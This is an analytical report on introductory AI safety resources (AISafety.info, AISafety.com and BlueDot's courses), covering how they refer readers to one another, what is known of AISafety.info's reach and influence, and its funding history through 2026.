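AISafety.info sends readers to both of the others. In a developer's undated copy of a page for beginners, the site recommends BlueDot's governance course for policymakers and its alignment course for people with technical backgrounds. It warns that BlueDot doesn't accept everyone and advises unsuccessful applicants to study the material on their own. It also recommends Miles's YouTube channel and says that he founded AISafety.info.

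The editors add that people who take the courses should read other views "to help avoid homogeneity in the field". This is sensible, since thousands of newcomers learn from the same curriculum. But their example, *The Most Important Century*, is a series of blog posts arguing that AI could make this century the most important in history, so it offers little challenge to the case for AI risk.

Another AISafety.info answer, *What training programs and courses are available for AI safety?*, sends readers to AISafety.com for current events, training programmes and self-study courses. This is a good division of labour, because application dates change too quickly for a small team of writers to track. Some of the answer's own course details are out of date. It calls AI Safety Fundamentals the standard first course and describes eight weeks of five hours each, or 40 hours in all, but BlueDot has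 since changed the names and the format, and its technical course now takes 30 hours.

In spring 2026, AISafety.com's front page called BlueDot's technical and governance courses the "standard intro course" and linked back to AISafety.info for people who wanted to learn what AI safety is. That link was at the bottom, below jobs, funding and donations, so newcomers would have to scroll past those to find a basic explanation.

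BlueDot doesn't seem to link back to AISafety.info or AISafety.com. In November 2026 neither its home page nor its technical course page named them, though individual course readings may include links. In earlier years, BlueDot's AI Safety Fundamentals website linked to AED's directory of communities, and AED took over managing the website's list of local groups.

BlueDot needs the other sites less, since it has its own short introduction, online community and grants. But it could help the people it turns down by sending them to AISafety.com, whose *Self-study* page lists courses that anyone can start without applying.

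### One reader's route

Suppose a translator watches one of Miles's videos in autumn 2026 and wonders why engineers couldn't just switch a dangerous AI off. She finds the answer on AISafety.info and spends an hour reading related ones. Later she wants to know whether someone without a technical background could help. The site's answer about training sends her to AISafety.com and mentions AI Safety Fundamentals. The old name might confuse her, but AISafety.com's front page points her to BlueDot.

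She takes the 90-minute course on BlueDot's website and decides to apply for AGI Strategy. She might get a place in an online group. If she doesn't, or would rather meet in person, she can look for a local group that teaches the same material. BlueDot Impact lets these groups use its discussion guides and almost all of its software.

AI Safety Montréal's free *AGI Strategy course* follows BlueDot's curriculum over five Monday evenings, from 23 November to 21 December 2026. It takes 10 to 12 people and requires no technical background. The materials are in English, but the discussions can be in French if enough people want that.

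She could easily have given up at several points. She has used at least four websites, and each team can see only part of her route. The AISafety.info team may know that she clicked a link to AISafety.com, but not that she later joined a course. BlueDot may know that she applied, but not that she started with a question about an off switch, unless it asks her.

If she misses the Montréal deadline, she can still look through AISafety.com's list of communities. *In-person AI safety communities* also includes online groups, such as the AISafety.com Reading Group. The group meets every two weeks to discuss a paper or essay and organises its meetings through AED's Discord server.

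## How many people AISafety.info reaches and what it does for them

The translator with the question about the off switch would count as one visitor to AISafety.info. If she were later surveyed about how she got into AI safety, she might name the site or, just as easily, Miles's video or BlueDot's course. Neither the visit nor the survey answer would show that the site had changed anything, because she could have searched for her question online and read someone else's answer.

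There is a little public evidence on AISafety.info's reach (how many people visit), very little on attribution (what people name when asked how they came to the subject), and apparently none on counterfactual influence (the difference the site itself made).

### Visitors

The best figure for AISafety.info's reach dates from autumn 2023, when a commenter on the team's funding application asked for visitor statistics. Steven Kaas replied that the site had had 15,000 unique visitors in the past 30 days. He thought little could be inferred from this about the longer term, because the team had been reworking the front page and improving the articles, and had done little to attract readers beyond a few link posts. The count also excluded visitors from the soft launch announcement.

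So the site got roughly 15,000 a month without much publicity. In a forum thread from before the soft launch, one team member put the figure at about 20,000 a month across the project's different web addresses, while another called traffic pretty low. Both could be right, since 20,000 is a small audience for a site meant to serve everyone. The person who asked also wanted to know how many visitors ended up wanting to get involved, but neither team member gave a number.

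Visitor counts are a crude measure. Someone who reads on a phone and a laptop may count twice, and someone who leaves after ten seconds counts the same as someone who stays for an hour. The commenter on the funding application also asked about average time on the site, but Kaas didn't give it.

No later visitor figure seems to be public. Kaas expected traffic to grow through partnerships, a probable mention in a Vox article and eventually a video on Miles's channel. It may have grown, so the 2023 figure isn't a reliable estimate of the site's audience in 2026.

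### What early readers said

One commenter on the soft launch announcement, who wasn't an expert in AI, read the opening section as if they knew nothing about the subject. The editors had written that AI systems were becoming increasingly capable, and the commenter asked what kind of systems these were and what they could do. The next sentence was about superhuman skill, and the commenter asked how an AI would get it. The commenter thought the editors would probably have lost a real beginner by the time they got to human extinction.

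The team found this helpful and explained that an overview for all audiences can leave gaps, run too long or cover too little, and that here they had room for a bit more text and some links. The same reader disliked the dotted underline and pop-up definition on every use of a technical term. The team promised to pass this on, but pointed out that people might come across an unexplained term and not realise that an earlier mention had a definition.

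Another reader thought the content looked great and would be very helpful for beginners, but found the navigation counterintuitive. Closing an answer didn't close the related questions that had opened with it, so the page became more cluttered the more they read, and they couldn't tell which question had led to which. The related-questions feature was supposed to keep a large site manageable, but the team agreed that it was confusing and already planned to change it.

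These comments are useful for finding faults, but they come from a forum where many people already know the argument. Even the reader who objected to the opening was imagining how a beginner would react. Nobody tested whether newcomers understood more after reading. The front page has also changed since, so the complaints about navigation may no longer apply.

The question-and-answer format has some indirect support. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* draws on two people who had each talked to around 100 researchers or academics about AI safety. It recommends explaining instead of trying to convince, being open to questions and not dismissing criticism. This advice suits a site built around readers' questions, although readers mostly can't object to an answer on a web page as they could in a conversation.

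### An hour of reading and an hour of watching

Kaas gives plausible reasons for having a website as well as a YouTube channel, but they don't show how much people benefit from visiting the site.

On 24 December 2025, the charity 80,000 Hours published figures for two long films about AI risk that it had released that year. The first, based on the AI 2027 scenario, had 8.9 million views and 1.4 million hours of watch time. The second, about the "MechaHitler" episode involving the chatbot Grok, had 2.7 million views and 419,000 hours of watch time. The charity estimated that, counting staff time, the films cost about $0.11 and $0.39 per hour watched, respectively.

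The charity guessed that an hour spent watching the videos was worth between a three-hundredth and a third of an hour spent reading its website. It expected viewers to be less engaged than readers and less likely to belong to its target audience. But viewers were less likely to have found 80,000 Hours without the videos, which makes each hour of watching more valuable.

The range is so wide that it could support almost any view of AISafety.info. Suppose the site still had 15,000 visitors a month, each stayed for four minutes (an invented figure), and an hour there was worth as much as an hour on the 80,000 Hours website. That would be 1,000 hours of reading a month. At a three-hundredth, the AI 2027 film would be worth about 4,700 hours of reading, and AISafety.info would match it in under five months. At a third, the film would be worth about 467,000 hours, and the site would take 39 years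 to match it.

There are also good reasons not to apply the estimate directly to AISafety.info. 80,000 Hours readers are often considering a career change, while someone on AISafety.info may only have followed a link from a friend. The films were cinematic stories for a mass audience. Miles's videos are more technical, as are many of his viewers, so the gap between watching him and reading his site may be smaller.

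80,000 Hours has much more viewing data than AISafety.info has published, but it hasn't worked out how to measure its impact either. It doesn't have good data on who watches or whether they change their behaviour. When a commenter asked what the team was evaluating for, the team replied that it had no final measure yet and didn't know how much impact it was having.

AISafety.info hopes to be the single link people send to their friends, but it is competing with films for this role. According to the same post, two people in a work chat at Constellation, a centre for AI safety researchers, said the AI 2027 film was the one thing they would recommend on AI risk, though two people are very little evidence.

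### How people say they found the field

In early 2021, AI Safety Support, a group that helped people get into the field, asked people interested in AI safety what was holding them back. Based on when the replies arrived, one of the organisers later estimated that half the respondents came from Miles's audience.

Her estimate covers only where respondents heard of the survey, which the organisers had spread as widely as they could. Some of Miles's viewers may have been interested in AI safety before they found him. The survey also took place around the time the FAQ project was starting, so it can't be evidence for the finished website. The estimate does suggest that Miles could get many interested people to act on a request, which matters because the project planned to rely on his channel for readers.

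The organiser also recalled that many respondents wanted help that already existed but that they hadn't heard of. She couldn't remember the share but put it between 20% and 70%. Academics were especially likely to want reading lists, overviews and project ideas. AISafety.info can already meet some of that need if people know about it.

More recent attribution evidence is also biased towards Miles. The poll of about 50 people on video makers covered YouTube but not websites. Even on the donation page for Stampy's AI Safety Info, one supporter wrote mainly about the importance of Miles's videos and added that Stampy looked promising too. Attribution tends to undercount a reference site, because people remember how they started better than what they looked up later. Someone who discovers the subject through a video and then uses the site to work through their doubts will probably name the video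 when asked what brought them in.

### What would show a difference

BlueDot's study of its 2022 students is the closest thing to counterfactual evidence for any of these introductions. AISafety.info couldn't easily do a similar study, because its readers don't fill in application forms and most never give a name.

The survey on AISafety.info's home page measures usefulness. The team could also get at least a rough idea of the site's influence by asking people where they would have looked without the site and writing to willing respondents a year later.

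The team would need to check whether the site's influence is good or bad, as well as how large it is. In its funding application, the team warned that the views the site presents, which are common in the AI safety community, might turn out to be wrong or badly thought out. It also warned that readers might learn how powerful AI may become but not how hard alignment is, which could happen even if every fact on the site were correct. A few questions before and after reading, such as how capable readers expect AI to become and how hard they think it will be to control, would help detect this second problem.

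### What funders have paid

Funders' decisions are another clue, since funders sometimes see unpublished information. By autumn 2023 AISafety.info had received about $46,000 from Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens, a small funder, and $54,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, both for writing fellowships. Lightspeed Grants had offered $75,000 for another fellowship but hadn't accepted a larger application to pay for developers.

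The site may also have benefited from a grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development (AED). The Long-Term Future Fund's *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations* includes $99,330 for AED to employ the equivalent of one and a quarter people for a year and cover web addresses and other expenses. AISafety.info was one of about 15 projects that AED had built, maintained or worked with closely, so its share was probably small.

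The team then nearly ran out of money. "Stampy is about to die," it wrote in an appeal on the donation site Every.org. Spending had fallen from the usual $12,000 a month to $6,000. The team promised to finish a video with Miles and a better chatbot that would satisfy the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an old and influential AI safety group. It asked for $40,000, which it said would last three to four months. That was correct at the usual rate of spending, but at the reduced rate the money would have lasted more than six months.

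The appeal is undated but probably from 2025. It mentions the unfinished video, whose script the team was testing in January 2025, and it was online by February 2026, when it had raised $375 from five supporters. By May 2026 the total was $395, about 1% of the goal.

The larger grants are in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of recommendations, which has $60,000 for AISafety.info in 2024, nothing in 2025 and two grants totaling $188,000 in 2026. The 2026 money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The same round includes $150,000 for AISafety.com.

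| Year | Recommended for AISafety.info | Whole funding round |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2024 | $60,000 | not stated |
| 2025 | none | $34.9 million |
| 2026 | $188,000 | $63.6 million |

The 2026 total includes a $26,000 matching pledge. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains that the funder pays such a pledge only as other people donate, at a rate that varies by recipient. If the rate is one to one, AISafety.info must raise $26,000 elsewhere to receive the full pledge. That could be difficult, given how the public appeal went.

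The site's 2026 grants are encouraging, but they may reflect the amount of money available as much as any new evidence about the site. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had expected to give out $14 million to $28 million in its main round, but gave out more than twice the top of that range. AISafety.info received about 0.3% of the total.

The earlier near-collapse also doesn't show that the site had little influence. The fund's evaluators estimate how much good additional money would do, not how much good a project has already done. A reference site with hundreds of finished answers can keep helping readers for years, even if funding another hundred would add little. The gap in 2025 is also ambiguous because the list doesn't include rejected applicants.

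Money was scarce for other projects too. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported in *April 2023* that the Long-Term Future Fund had accepted 50% of the applications it considered between January 2022 and April 2023. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues reported a rate of 23.7% for the following 11 months. Both figures exclude applications the fund rejected without a full review. Weaker applications may explain some of the fall, but it probably also became harder for a project of the same quality to get a grant.

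Other introductory projects had similar trouble. AI Safety Support closed after its organiser burnt out and its money ran out while it waited for a decision from the Long-Term Future Fund, as the organiser explained in the comments on *Shutting down AI Safety Support*. AI Safety Camp, which gives newcomers a research project, warned that it might have to end. Around the same time, an assessment it had commissioned put its cost at $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. The camp survived, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended grants for it in 2025 and 2026.

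Gavin Leech, who makes grants through the funding platform Manifund, gave $5,000 to Apart Research in June 2025 and compared it with BlueDot, AISafety.info, AI Safety Camp and Non-Trivial, which runs programmes for teenagers. All of them reach people early on, and he wrote that three of the four also struggled to get institutional funding. His comment, in Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, shows that at least one funder grouped AISafety.info with much larger organisations, but he was explaining a grant to Apart and wasn't assessing the site.

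AISafety.info usually spends $12,000 a month, so the part of its 2026 funding that doesn't depend on matching would last about 13 months. A follow-up survey of its readers would use very little of that money.
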